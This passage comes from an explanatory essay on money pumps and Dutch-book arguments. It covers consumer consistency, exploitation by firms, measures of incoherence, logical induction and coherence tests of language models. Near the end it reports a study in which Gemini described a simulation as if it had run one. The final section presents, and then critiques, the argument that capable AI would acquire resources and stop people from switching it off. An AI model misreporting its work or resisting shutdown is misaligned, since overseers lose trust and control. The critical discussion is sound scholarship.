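The link between consistency and wealth is a correlation. Choi and colleagues think that their experiment measures a general ability to make good decisions, and that this ability helps people build wealth. But people who are careful with numbers may do well both in the experiment and with their savings, without consistency itself making them richer. In either case, the result isn't evidence of money pumps, because nobody recorded whether anyone profited at the expense of the less consistent households.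 Those households may have chosen poor investments or saved too little without anyone trading against them.

More recent evidence makes a general ability less likely. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two years of supermarket records for 1,055 Chinese shoppers with the same people's choices in an experiment very like the Dutch one. Their consistency in buying meat and vegetables was unrelated to their consistency in the experiment. Another 302 shoppers did three different experimental tasks, and those who were consistent in one tended to be fairly consistent in the others. Consistency in the supermarket also carried over a little from one kind of food to another and from one period to the next.

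Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be a set of separate skills. Scores in the experiment depended partly on cognitive ability and on practice with the task. Supermarket purchases were more random and depended on seasons, discounts and the time of day. Some of that randomness may hide a real connection between the two scores, since noise in a measure weakens its correlation with other measures. But the finding still makes it risky to infer how a person manages her money from her score in a 25-question experiment.

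### How much a trader could take from a grocery shopper

The woman with the apples and pears spends 28 euros over the two weeks. Suppose a trader could buy her week 1 basket at week 2 prices for 10 euros and sell it to her in week 1 for 14, and could also buy her week 2 basket at week 1 prices for 10 euros and sell it to her in week 2 for 14. He would make 8 euros, or 29 per cent of what she spends.

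Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, used this percentage to measure how serious an inconsistency is. They applied it to two years of food purchases by 494 American households in the early 1990s. They found that 396 households were inconsistent at some point, but most of the inconsistencies were small. A typical one would have let the trader take about 6 per cent of the household's food spending, or $12.80 out of an average of $213 a month.

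Nobody actually took this money from the households. Echenique and colleagues call the trader a fictional character, and he would struggle in practice because he would have to buy fruit at next week's prices. They also couldn't rule out that the households were perfectly consistent. Their data contained shelf prices, which can differ from what people pay at the till, and such errors could have produced inconsistencies of the size they found. However, their test tends to miss real inconsistencies, so it doesn't show that the households were consistent either. Poorer, older and less educated households had larger inconsistencies, as in the Dutch experiment. Household size also had an effect, which the Dutch summary doesn't mention.

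Shoppers may also have good reasons for their choices that the records don't show. Arkes and colleagues retell an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket but takes an apple when there are two. Someone who recorded only his choices would find that adding an apple changed his preference between an apple and nothing. But he is consistently following a rule not to take the last apple, and it is hard to see how anyone could make money from him because of it.

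### How competition can protect people

Even someone with a real inconsistency may be safe if several traders compete for her business. In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018), a set of lecture slides, the economist David Laibson gives the example of a person who wrongly believes that eating an apple will save his life. He would pay $10 million for one, but his mistake costs him nothing because sellers charge everybody the same market price. If he believes that only apples from one farm will save him, and the farmer knows this, the farmer will charge him much more.

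Laibson then shows how the same difference affects people whose preferences change over time. In a version of his example with chocolate, a woman has three bars for today, two for tomorrow and one for the day after. Her enjoyment of a day's chocolate is the logarithm of the amount she eats, so each extra piece adds less than the one before. She always counts each later day's enjoyment half as much as the current day's. So today she cares equally about tomorrow and the day after, and would like to have the same amount on both. But tomorrow she will care twice as much about that day's chocolate as about the next day's, and she doesn't foresee this change.

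A trader with no competitors can exploit her twice. Today he offers her equal amounts of chocolate on the last two days and keeps a little for himself. Tomorrow he offers to move some of the last day's chocolate forward and again keeps a little. Each time, he gives her just enough to make her accept.

| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
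| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

With one trader, she ends up with less chocolate on all three days than she had at the start. She accepts both offers because each leaves her no worse off by her own valuation at the time. At the start, her bars are worth ln 3 + ½(ln 2 + ln 1) ≈ 1.445 to her, and the first trade leaves her with the same value. The next day, the 1.46 bars she has for each remaining day are worth about 0.564 to her, and so are the 1.84 and 0.92 bars the trader offers in exchange.

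When traders compete, none of them can profit from someone who changes her mind, because another would offer her a better price. She swaps half a bar of chocolate due tomorrow for half a bar due on the last day, and tomorrow she swaps it back. She has made two pointless trades but hasn't lost any chocolate.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this. In a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. This holds whatever she believes about her own future behaviour, even if her preferences change from day to day. The theorem assumes that her preferences are time-separable, meaning roughly that her enjoyment of one day's chocolate doesn't depend on how much she eats on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that people with changing tastes can in general be money-pumped,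 and offers a different condition that would also protect them.

The theorem also assumes that trading is free. In an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) dropped this assumption and found that a Dutch book is then plausible only if people are wrong about their own future behaviour. Suppose the woman has to give up a tenth of a bar from that day's chocolate for each trade. She still thinks both trades worth making, and she ends up with 2.9, 1.9 and 1 bars. If she had known today that she would undo the trade tomorrow, she would not have made it. According to Laibson, someone with correct foresight is safe from the lone trader too. The woman who pays 5 euros whenever her favourite phone tariff changes is in a similar position to the chocolate eater. Competition could lower the phone company's fee, but not to zero if switching tariffs really costs something.

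Competition doesn't guarantee that people do well, either. Suppose the woman starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 bars for the three days. Today she trades half a bar from tomorrow for half a bar now, expecting to eat 3, 1.5 and 1.5. Tomorrow she moves half a bar forward from the last day, so she actually eats 3, 2 and 1. She eats six bars either way, and no trader gains at her expense. But by her preferences today, the result is worth about 1.445 to her, compared with 1.466 for what she started with. She is also worse off by her preferences tomorrow and on the last day, so by her preferences on every day, she would have been better off if she had never been able to trade.

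### Incoherent prices in a market

Competition among traders also tends to remove incoherent prices. In a prediction market, traders buy tickets that pay a dollar if some event happens. Suppose one of three candidates must win an election, and the tickets on them cost 40, 35 and 21 cents. A trader who buys one of each pays 96 cents and collects a dollar whoever wins. A bookmaker would make the same trade against a person whose betting quotients added up to 0.96.

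But market prices aren't one person's credences. Three people may have sold the trader his tickets. The first thinks the leading candidate has at most a 40 per cent chance, the second thinks the next one has at most 35, and the third gives the last at most 21. Each of them can have coherent credences. None of the sellers is certain to lose, and two of them will keep what the trader paid them. So the trader's profit shows that someone can make money from incoherent prices, but it doesn't show that an incoherent person lost that money.

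The trader's purchases also push the prices up, so less profit remains. But if the fees for the three trades total more than 4 cents, nobody has a reason to make them, and the incoherent prices can last.

### Firms that profit from inconsistency

Some businesses do better than the imaginary letting agent by making one sale in which the customer doesn't notice or foresee part of the cost. Laibson reports an experiment by Hossain and Morgan, who sold goods in 80 auctions on eBay and varied the shipping charge at random. They took in an average of $7.54 when shipping was free and $10.14, including shipping, when it cost $3.99. Buyers bid less for the goods when there was a shipping charge, but not by nearly enough to offset it.

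Ramsey objected to this kind of inconsistency. The buyers paid different amounts for the same thing because the price came in two parts instead of one. Hossain and Morgan set the charges at random, so we can be fairly confident that the shipping charge caused the difference. These buyers paid about a third more because of how the seller presented the price, whereas Arkes and colleagues found little evidence that framing costs people money.

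The effect was smaller when buyers could see the shipping charge more easily. In 76 later auctions of iPods, Brown, Hossain and Morgan estimated that each extra dollar of shipping raised the seller's revenue by $1.13 if buyers saw the charge only at checkout, and by 66 cents if it was at the top of the auction page.

Laibson uses a model he developed with Xavier Gabaix in 2006 to explain why an honest competitor may not put an end to this. Suppose a bank account costs 100 euros a year to provide. Half of the customers are naive and run up 60 euros each in fees they didn't expect. The other half avoid the fees, but would each pay 10 euros to be spared the effort. Competition forces the bank's profit to zero, so it charges 70 euros for the account and makes up the rest from the fees.

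| | Bank with hidden fees | Honest bank |
|---|---|---|
| Naive customer | 70 + 60 = €130 | €100 |
| Careful customer | 70 + 10 = €80 | €100 |

An honest bank would have to charge 100 euros. Careful customers prefer the bank with hidden fees because naive customers pay part of their costs. Naive customers also prefer it, because they think they will pay 70 euros. If the honest bank explains the fees to them, they become careful customers, who are also better off staying with the other bank. The honest bank therefore gains nothing by warning them, even in a competitive market.

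A gym can make money from a customer's wrong prediction in much the same way. Suppose it charges 50 euros a month for membership or 8 euros a visit. A man who expects to go ten times a month joins, since ten single visits would cost 80 euros. If he goes only four times, he pays 12.50 euros a visit, and 18 euros a month more than he would have paid for single visits. Like the woman with the chocolate, he plans around a wrong prediction of what he will want later.

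None of these customers is the victim of a Dutch book in the strict sense, because their losses weren't guaranteed. The gym member might have gone ten times, and the bank's customer might have read the terms. For some, the problem is also more a lack of information than inconsistency. Laibson quotes a survey in which only 3 per cent of printer buyers said they had known the price of ink per page, and in his own example, four years of ink for a $30 printer costs $2,400. A buyer with coherent credences could underestimate that cost. Still, even without a cycle, the sellers profit from people who mispredict their own behaviour or whose choices depend on how a price is presented.

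### Why money pumps are rarely seen

Economists have sometimes treated the rarity of money pumps as a reason to assume that people are consistent. As Laibson describes the argument, inconsistent people would either go bankrupt and stop mattering to the economy or keep losing money. We don't observe such losses, so there can't be many inconsistent people. Laibson and Yariv's theorem weakens this inference, because if competition protects inconsistent consumers, we should expect to see few Dutch books even when many consumers are inconsistent.

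*Real-world examples of money-pumping?* describes a months-long search that found no convincing example of money-pumping, and suggests several reasons why. A pump may be too difficult to set up, the profit from each trade may be too small, or people may notice what is happening and refuse to trade.

In a passage from his dissertation quoted in the same discussion, the philosopher Nick Beckstead favours the last of these. He grants that perhaps nobody offers people the right trades, but finds it more plausible that people don't follow their preferences as rigidly as the argument assumes. On his account, when people see that their preferences would expose them to a money pump, they either change the preferences or stop acting on some of them. He concludes that money pumps are no practical danger to people. He adds that being open to one in theory may still be a failure of perfect rationality,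 but that this doesn't mean we have a better way to choose.

The arbitrage experiments support Beckstead, at least when the trades come quickly and the loss is obvious. They are also evidence that pumps are hard to set up, because the experimenters had to ask people for their prices and then arrange trades to fit them. Outside a laboratory, people can take the offer itself as a warning. One commenter pointed out that someone who is offered a bet by a stranger that looks too easy to exploit has good reason to think it's a losing bet and refuse it.

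Small profits probably explain the grocery case. The trader would have to study a household's purchases for months to earn about $13 from a typical inconsistency. Echenique and colleagues calculate that 26 shopping periods allow more than 10²⁵ possible cycles, so searching for the most profitable one would be a huge task. A computer can quickly check whether a household is inconsistent, but that check doesn't identify the most profitable cycle. Large firms can avoid this work, since a bank that charges everyone the same hidden fee doesn't need to know anybody's preferences in detail.

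It can also be hard to recognise a money pump. Another commenter described people who take out an expensive loan every month to get their pay two weeks early. A man who borrows 500 euros each time and pays 50 in interest spends 600 euros a year on interest, and he could escape by going without 500 euros once. This looks very much like going round a cycle and paying each time, but as the discussion pointed out, he may consistently care a great deal about having money two weeks sooner. Similarly, a regular gambler may be paying for the excitement. To call either case a money pump, we would need evidence that the person prefers something else at other times, such as repeated attempts to stop.

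People who repeatedly lose money may protect themselves by noticing, but only after a while. One commenter in the discussion said that customers of Swoopo, a penny-auction site that charged bidders a fee for every bid whether or not they won, seemed gradually to realise how it was taking their money, and left. That would limit what the site could take from any one bidder, but it could still make money as long as enough new bidders replaced those who left.

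## Measuring incoherence in agents with limited computation

Someone who notices that her prices for two tickets add up to 1.02 euros can lower one of them. She can't do this for everything she believes, because the probability axioms also apply to claims whose logical connections she has never worked out. The practical questions for people and computers are how incoherent they are and whether becoming more coherent is worth the effort.

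### Why full coherence is out of reach

The axioms require a credence of 1 in everything that must be true, so a person would have to recognise every logical truth to satisfy them. Philosophers call this ability logical omniscience, and nobody comes close to it if mathematical truths count as well. Suppose a woman has never looked up the millionth digit of pi and has a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten possibilities. Her credences seem sensible and add up to 1, but nine of the ten claims are necessarily false, so the axioms require a credence of 0 in each of those and 1 in the other. A bookmaker who has computed the digit, but otherwise knows no more than she does, can sell her tickets on the nine wrong ones for 10 cents each, and she is certain to lose 90 cents.

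More computing power would not fully solve the problem. Kurt Gödel's work implies that no program, however long it runs, can be certain of the standard axioms of arithmetic and also have coherent credences in every arithmetical statement.

Even when the possibilities are finite, checking credences for coherence can take too long to be practical. Suppose a host has invited 50 people to a party and is certain of 200 claims of the form "Anna will come, or Ben will come, or Clara will stay away". If some guest list makes all 200 claims true, her credences are coherent, because they match those of someone certain that exactly those guests will come. If no guest list does, a credence of 1 in each claim breaks the axioms. So a quick way to check credences for coherence would also be a quick way to tell whether any set of such claims can all be true. Computer scientists call this the satisfiability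 problem. They have looked for a quick general method for decades, and most believe that none exists. With 50 guests, trying every guest list would mean checking about 10¹⁵ of them, and each further guest doubles the number.

The bookmaker faces the same difficulty, because he can't know that he has a Dutch book until he has worked out whether the claims can all be true, which the host couldn't do. Suppose she has a credence of only 0.999 in each of the 200 claims, and he sells her a one-euro ticket on each for a total of 199.80 euros. If the claims can't all be true, he pays out at most 199 euros and keeps at least 80 cents. If they can, he may have to pay out 200 euros and lose 20 cents.

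Coherence alone can take little computation. The host could pick one guest list at random and be certain of it. Every claim about the party would then have a credence of 0 or 1, which she could work out in seconds. Her credences would be perfectly coherent, but the guest list would almost certainly be wrong. It is hard to make a large set of reasonable opinions coherent without making them worse.

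### Loss as a share of what is at risk

Credences of 0.51 and 0.51 in a claim and its negation seem less incoherent than credences of 0.6 and 0.6. The size of the certain loss doesn't measure this difference, because a bookmaker can make any certain loss larger by raising the stakes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, therefore divide the loss by the amount that one side puts at risk. The degree of incoherence is the highest such ratio that an opponent can force.

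Talbott's agent, with credences of 0.51 and 0.51, loses 0.02 dollars on the 1.02 she pays for her two one-dollar tickets. Her rate of loss is therefore

0.02 / 1.02 ≈ 2.0%

For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, it is 0.20/1.20, or about 17 per cent.

We could also divide by what her opponent puts at risk. He could lose 49 cents on each of the two 51-cent tickets, so his rate of profit is 0.02/0.98, again about 2 per cent. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) adds a viewpoint that belongs to neither side. From that viewpoint, one natural choice is to divide by the tickets' total face value, which gives 0.02/2, or 1 per cent.

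The choice can change which of two people is rated more incoherent. Suppose one woman has a credence of 0.40 in each of three runners winning a race, so the bookmaker sells her three one-euro tickets. Another has a credence of 0.25 in each, so he buys three from her.

| | Three credences of 0.40 | Three credences of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain loss | €0.20 | €0.25 |
| Most she could lose, adding up the tickets | €1.20 | €2.25 |
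| Most he could lose, adding up the tickets | €1.80 | €0.75 |
| Loss as a share of her risk | 17% | 11% |
| Loss as a share of his risk | 11% | 33% |
| Loss as a share of face value | 7% | 8% |

The first woman is more incoherent by the share of her own risk, and the second by the other two measures.

Adding up the risks also makes a repeated mistake count only once, which matters to the philosopher Julia Staffel because she wants to measure how incoherent a person is overall. Suppose one woman has credences of 0.52 and 0.52 in a single claim and its negation, while another has credences of 0.51 and 0.51 in each of ten unrelated pairs. The first loses 0.04 of the 1.04 she risks, or 3.8 per cent. The second loses 0.20 of 10.20, or 2.0 per cent, the same as if she had made her mistake once. If we divide instead by the largest amount at risk on any single ticket, the first scores 0.04/0.52,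 about 0.08, and the second 0.20/0.51, about 0.39. This measure counts every mistake, so it ranks the second woman as more incoherent.

I doubt that any single one of these measures is correct for every purpose. A trader with little capital would look at the profit on his own money, while someone deciding how much of her thinking needs correcting would want to count all her mistakes.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose using such rates to guide people who are uncertain about logic and mathematics. The statistician Leonard Savage had earlier asked how a theory of probability could allow people to learn something just by thinking or calculating. A rate at least measures how incoherent the woman who is unsure about pi is, instead of only classing her as incoherent. But she can't work out her own rate without knowing which claims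 about pi can be true, so it is easier for someone else to assess her with it than for her to use it as a guide.

### Approximate coherence and its price

Staffel argues that it is worth getting closer to coherence even if nobody can be fully coherent. David Thorstad sets out the main results behind her case in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*. One is that, on many plausible ways of measuring accuracy, someone who moves in a straight line from incoherent credences towards the nearest coherent ones becomes more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be, even if she stops halfway.

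The man with the barbecue has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in a dry day. A common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared differences between a person's credence in each claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. His inaccuracy is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains.

| Credences in rain and in a dry day | Inaccuracy, rain or dry | Certain loss on two one-euro tickets |
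|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.520 | 20 cents |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.505 | 10 cents |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.500 | nothing |

However, becoming coherent could also make him less accurate. If he moved to 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for a dry day, he would be coherent, but his inaccuracy would rise to 1.62 if it rained. To move in the right direction, he has to know which coherent credences are nearest to his own. This is easy with two claims about the weather, but for the host with 200 claims it is at least as hard as checking whether her credences are coherent.

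Thorstad accepts these results but thinks they leave out how people arrive at their credences. His examples concern methods of thinking, such as a rule for choosing a car. Suppose a woman cares about price first and safety second. If she always takes the cheaper car, her choices never form a cycle, but she will buy a far less safe car to save a few dollars. She can do better by taking the safer car whenever the prices differ by less than 1,000 dollars.

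| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

She now prefers A to B and B to C because the safer option costs only 400 dollars more in the first case and 800 in the second. But C is 1,200 dollars cheaper than A, so she prefers C to A. Her preferences form the same cycle as the tenant's, even though her rule is better.

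Judgements of fact can be incoherent in the same way. To guess which of two cities is larger, a man might check clues in order of reliability, such as whether each has an airport, and stop at the first clue that favours one of them. He would probably do better to keep going until one city is two clues ahead, but then he may stop early in one comparison and late in another. In Thorstad's example with five clues, he judges C larger than A after two clues, without reaching the remaining three, which favour A. He also judges A larger than B and B larger than C, so his three judgements can't all be true.

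A person who uses several methods also risks having unstable preferences. Thorstad imagines a shopper who thinks carefully about which cereal to buy and then buys the same one every week out of habit. The packets slowly shrink and the price rises. One day she thinks again and switches brands, although nothing has changed since the week before. Her preferences are unstable, but she ends up with a better cereal than a shopper who always follows one crude rule.

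These examples are compatible with the results about accuracy. If the man who compares cities could make his final judgements coherent without effort, he might well improve them. But he has to use some method, and the methods that guarantee coherence may be worse or take too much effort. Thorstad claims only that the trade-off occurs often, and he doesn't measure how often. He also relies on examples in which the more flexible rule is fairly obviously better.

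If he is right, someone who believes that people must be as coherent as possible has to explain why they should accept worse judgements in exchange for coherence. She could say that rationality requires coherence, but that coherence isn't always what people ought to aim for. Or she could let accuracy count towards rationality too, but then she needs a way to weigh it against coherence.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a co-author of the 2016 review that found little evidence that incoherence harms people, is more sceptical. He thinks we should reason by the axioms at most in "small worlds" like lotteries, where we can list everything that might happen. In most of life, he argues, we should judge a rule of thumb by how well it works where we use it, even if it sometimes produces incoherent answers. For example, some managers assume that a customer who has bought nothing for nine months won't come back. In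 2008, Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim found that this rule predicted customers' purchases better than a complex statistical model.

The example shows that a simple rule can be accurate, but a single cut-off at nine months is perfectly coherent. Thorstad's car buyer is better evidence that an incoherent method can be the sensible one. She buys a car only every few years and would probably notice a money pump, so she risks little by using the better rule.

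### Prices that no quick trader can beat

The woman who is unsure about pi loses to a bookmaker who has already computed the digit. A standard for agents with limited computation could require only that they be safe from exploiters whose computation is also limited. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed this idea in *Logical Induction* (2016).

"Logical Induction" imagines a market in tickets on mathematical claims. Each ticket pays a dollar if its claim is true. The market sets new prices every day, while a separate process slowly proves one theorem after another. The traders are computer programs, and the time each one takes to choose its trades for the day may grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

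A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below a fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. We calculate these gains and losses under every assignment of true and false to the claims that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The prices meet what Garrabrant and colleagues call the logical induction criterion if no quick trader can exploit the market.

Suppose the market keeps pricing a claim and its negation at 51 cents each. Every day, a very simple trader can sell one ticket on each for a total of $1.02 and owe exactly $1, gaining 2 cents without risk. If this went on forever, its gains would grow without limit, so a market that meets the criterion must eventually bring the sum of the two prices closer to $1. The same applies to a gap of any other size between the sum and $1.

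If a program can quickly write down true claims of a certain kind long before anyone proves them, the market must also learn to price those claims close to a dollar without waiting for the proofs. Otherwise the program could buy a ticket on one of them for 90 cents, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and buy the next. It would never have more than 90 cents at risk, and it would gain without limit if the market went on underpricing such claims.

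When no quick trader can find a pattern in a group of claims, their prices approach how often such claims are true. For example, the market may have to price a ticket on a digit of pi that is too far along to compute in time. If quick traders can find no pattern in such digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The woman's credence of 0.1 breaks the probability axioms, but by this standard it is a reasonable price until someone can compute the digit.

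Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their program works through a growing list of possible traders, limits how much each may lose, and combines all their trades. Each day, it looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the rules require each trader to change its trades smoothly as prices change. Without this requirement, a trader could buy whenever the price was 50 cents or less and sell whenever it was higher, and no price would keep its possible gain close to zero.

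The criterion allows a great deal of incoherence in the short run. A trader can make only a limited profit in any finite number of days, so the market's prices over those days don't affect whether it meets the criterion. The market could price a claim and its negation at 51 cents each for a billion days, lose 20 million dollars to the simple trader, and still meet the criterion if it corrected the prices afterwards. The program is also far too slow for practical use. Its existence shows that an agent who isn't logically omniscient can become coherent in the long run, but not how much a real agent with a few years and a limited budget might lose on the way.

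### Dutch books against language models

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can't have coherent degrees of belief. Such a model divides a total probability of 1 among all the strings of words that could come next. A coherent agent would have a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including "it isn't both raining and not raining" and "it isn't both snowing and not snowing", but the model can't give a probability of 1 to two different strings.

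This argument treats the probability that a model will produce a sentence as its credence that the sentence is true. One could reply that a person may be certain of two facts about the weather and still be very unlikely to mention either. In any case, a bookmaker would ask for the price at which the model would bet on a sentence, rather than use the probability that the model produces it.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, did something close to this. They asked three language models for the probabilities of future events. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B work through a problem in text before they answer, and the older Qwen 2.5 32B doesn't. The 30 sets of questions, ten for each of three requirements, were taken or adapted from the forecasting questions in ForecastBench. Gemini gave these answers when it received each question in a separate chat.

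| Requirement | One question | Related question |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | China will blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | It will not: 88% |
| A narrower claim is no more likely than a broader one | Russia will control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | At least 75%: 80% |
| Two wordings of one claim are equally likely | At least 1,000 deaths in conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | A death toll of four figures: 10% |

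At these prices, a bookmaker could sell Gemini both tickets on Taiwan for 1.23 dollars, pay out one dollar, and keep 23 cents. By the measure based on the victim's own risk, Gemini would lose about 19 per cent of the 1.23 dollars it risked.

When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the requirement in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and requirement. All three models did much better when asked related questions one after another in the same chat. Gemini's answers were incoherent in three of the 30 sets and Gemma's in one. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that lasts from one chat to the next.

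This resembles Rabinowicz's point that a Dutch book works on someone who considers each bet separately. In a single chat, the model's earlier price is part of its input, so it can adjust the next price to fit. Someone who opens two chats may still be able to exploit it. Whether we should call the model incoherent then depends on whether two chats are more like one person or like Christensen's husband and wife, who disagree although neither is irrational. If one company's money backs the bets in both chats, the company loses money whether or not we call the model incoherent.

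The figures for separate chats probably overstate how firmly the models hold incoherent opinions. Filbry and colleagues counted even the smallest discrepancy as a violation, and they sampled the models' answers with some randomness. A model that gave 30 per cent one time and 35 the next would fail the test of two wordings even if the wordings were identical. Such a model would resemble the woman who names two prices for one bet, and a patient trader could still profit from it.

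Some of the paired questions also differ slightly in meaning. In one pair, the first question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the second is whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70 and 60 per cent, respectively, could be coherent.

Filbry and colleagues ignore the size of a violation on the grounds that a bookmaker can scale up any certain loss. Schervish and colleagues' rates solve this scaling problem, and applying one to these answers would show whether most of the violations are as large as the one about Taiwan.

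The Dutch-book test doesn't compare the forecasts with what happened, so it gives no evidence that they were inaccurate. None of the models lost money either, because nobody placed any bets.

Another of their tests did have correct answers. They invented families of proteins, gave the models all the relevant probabilities and some experimental results, and asked how likely each protein was. In one example, the correct probability of the leading candidate was 0.967. Gemma gave 0.643 when it had to answer immediately, and 0.967 when it could work through the calculation first. A harder version needed a computer simulation. When Gemini couldn't run one, it described a simulation as if it had run it and gave a probability of 0.847 for a protein whose correct probability was about 0.261. When it could write and run its own program, it gave 0.266. The models had usually set up the problem correctly,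 so in these cases they went wrong mainly because they couldn't do the calculation.

### Predictions that should agree

A forecaster can also be incoherent over time. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) compares a forecaster's present prediction with the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. The two should agree. If they don't, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit, much as in Lewis's argument for conditionalisation.

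For example, a woman has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow. She will look at her barometer tonight and thinks it equally likely to rise or fall. If it rises, her credence in rain will be 0.3, and if it falls, 0.7. The average is 0.5, so her present credence is 0.1 higher than her plans imply. Reason and colleagues call the size of this mismatch the total variation distance, written here as D. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that her present credences and the average of her planned credences give to any event.

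Suppose she has 110 euros. The bookmaker makes three trades with her, all at prices she considers fair.

| Step | Her cash if the barometer rises | Her cash if it falls |
|---|---|---|
| She buys a ticket for €60 that pays €100 if it rains | €50 | €50 |
| She sells, for €50, a promise to pay 100 times tonight's credence in euros | €100 | €100 |
| Tonight she pays what she promised | €70 | €30 |
| She sells an identical rain ticket at tonight's price | €100 | €100 |

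Tomorrow the two rain tickets cancel each other out. She ends up with 100 euros whatever the barometer and the weather do, so she has lost 10 of her 110 euros, or one eleventh. The bookmaker doesn't need to predict which way the barometer will move, because her promise pays exactly what he needs to buy the second ticket.

Reason and colleagues prove that the largest share of her wealth that anyone can take for certain in this way is

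D / (1 + D)

With D = 0.1, this is 0.1/1.1, again one eleventh. Their rule requires her to always have enough cash to cover the most she could owe on everything she has sold, without counting tickets she holds. If the stake is S, she loses S × D and must still have S left to cover the rain ticket she sold. She must therefore start with at least S × (1 + D), and dividing the loss by this amount gives the formula. For credences of 0.51 and 0.51, the first measure gave 0.02/1.02, which has the same form.

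The formula doesn't show that either prediction is inaccurate, since the true chance of rain might be 0.6, 0.5 or something else. The amount it gives is the most a bookmaker could take from a forecaster who accepted every fair bet, not money that anyone has lost.

Reason and colleagues measured the incoherence of actual forecasting methods, including statistical models and neural networks but no language models. They repeatedly updated each method on imaginary data drawn from its own predictions. A coherent method's predictions change as it learns, but the average change is zero. The incoherence score compares the average change with how much the predictions vary.

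The most accurate method was often not the most coherent. One or other of the two versions of TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, was the most accurate method on seven of eight datasets. But on all five datasets that involved sorting cases into categories, TabPFN's incoherence score was at least about ten times that of another method, which was nearly coherent but generally less accurate.

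Incoherence could do harm even without a bookmaker. In one experiment, a simple incoherent model chose which data to collect next. Two standard formulas for the value of new data agree for a coherent model but not for an incoherent one. When the model used one formula, it learned less than it would have by choosing at random. When it used the other, it did almost as well as a fully coherent model.

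Reason and colleagues then tested eight other models on a different task. The two formulas disagreed on 26 to 80 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. Two models were about equally incoherent, but one lost more than eight times as much per disagreement, on average, as the other. Across the eight, the average loss per disagreement had no correlation with how incoherent a model was, and depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were to begin with.

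## Whether the risk of exploitation makes capable artificial agents coherent

Reason and colleagues' forecasting models could be both accurate and incoherent. Some AI safety researchers expect this combination to disappear as machines become more capable, because an incoherent machine would keep losing things it values.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, later developed it. In outline:

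1. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility can end up with a dominated outcome, which means that it could have had something better in some respect it cares about and worse in none.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will avoid dominated outcomes.

Therefore, a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximised expected utility.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first step with a money pump that leaves someone holding the slice of pizza they started with and one cent poorer. The words "as if" mean that the machine's choices must fit a utility function, but the machine needn't contain one or calculate anything.

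People who make this argument usually add that such a machine could be dangerous. More money and computing power would probably help it achieve its goal, whatever that was, and it would achieve less if somebody switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off.

Gustafsson's claim that cyclic preferences are irrational isn't enough to support the argument, which is a prediction about machines. A machine might work for years without meeting anyone like the letting agent, and its incoherence would then cost it nothing. Even if it sometimes lost money, its developers might not train the incoherence out because they had worse faults to fix.

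### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion rules out almost nothing. Suppose a robot drives in circles until its battery runs out. If we give a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which it does this and 0 to every other, the robot maximises expected utility. The tenant who pays 30 euros to end up in her own flat also maximises expected utility, if we suppose that she wants a history with exactly those moves and fees. Testing the robot in many situations doesn't avoid the problem, because we can give a utility of 1 to every history in which it follows its program at each step.

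The usual reply is to limit what the utility function may depend on. If the tenant cares only about which flat she has and how much money she has, no utility function fits her three moves, and the 30 euros are a loss again. This assumption is reasonable for many machines. A company that builds a trading program wants it to make money, not to carry out some particular series of trades. But the prediction then depends on knowing what the machine values, and the argument was attractive because it seemed not to require that.

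The philosopher Adam Bales, who has analysed the argument premise by premise, suggests two ways to fill the gap. We could study what goals current training methods give systems, or assume that capable machines will have fairly simple utility functions. One of his examples is a function that adds one unit for every game of chess won, at any place or time. A machine with this function could use almost any amount of computing power. We would also have to limit the beliefs we attribute to the machine, because otherwise we could describe the robot as a chess player certain that driving in circles wins games.

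Shah commented on *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 forum post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. He wrote that coherence alone can't show that capable machines are dangerous, because we also need a reason to expect them to pursue goals. He thinks there are plausible reasons, though they don't come from money pumps, so he doesn't conclude that capable machines will be safe.

### Preferences with gaps

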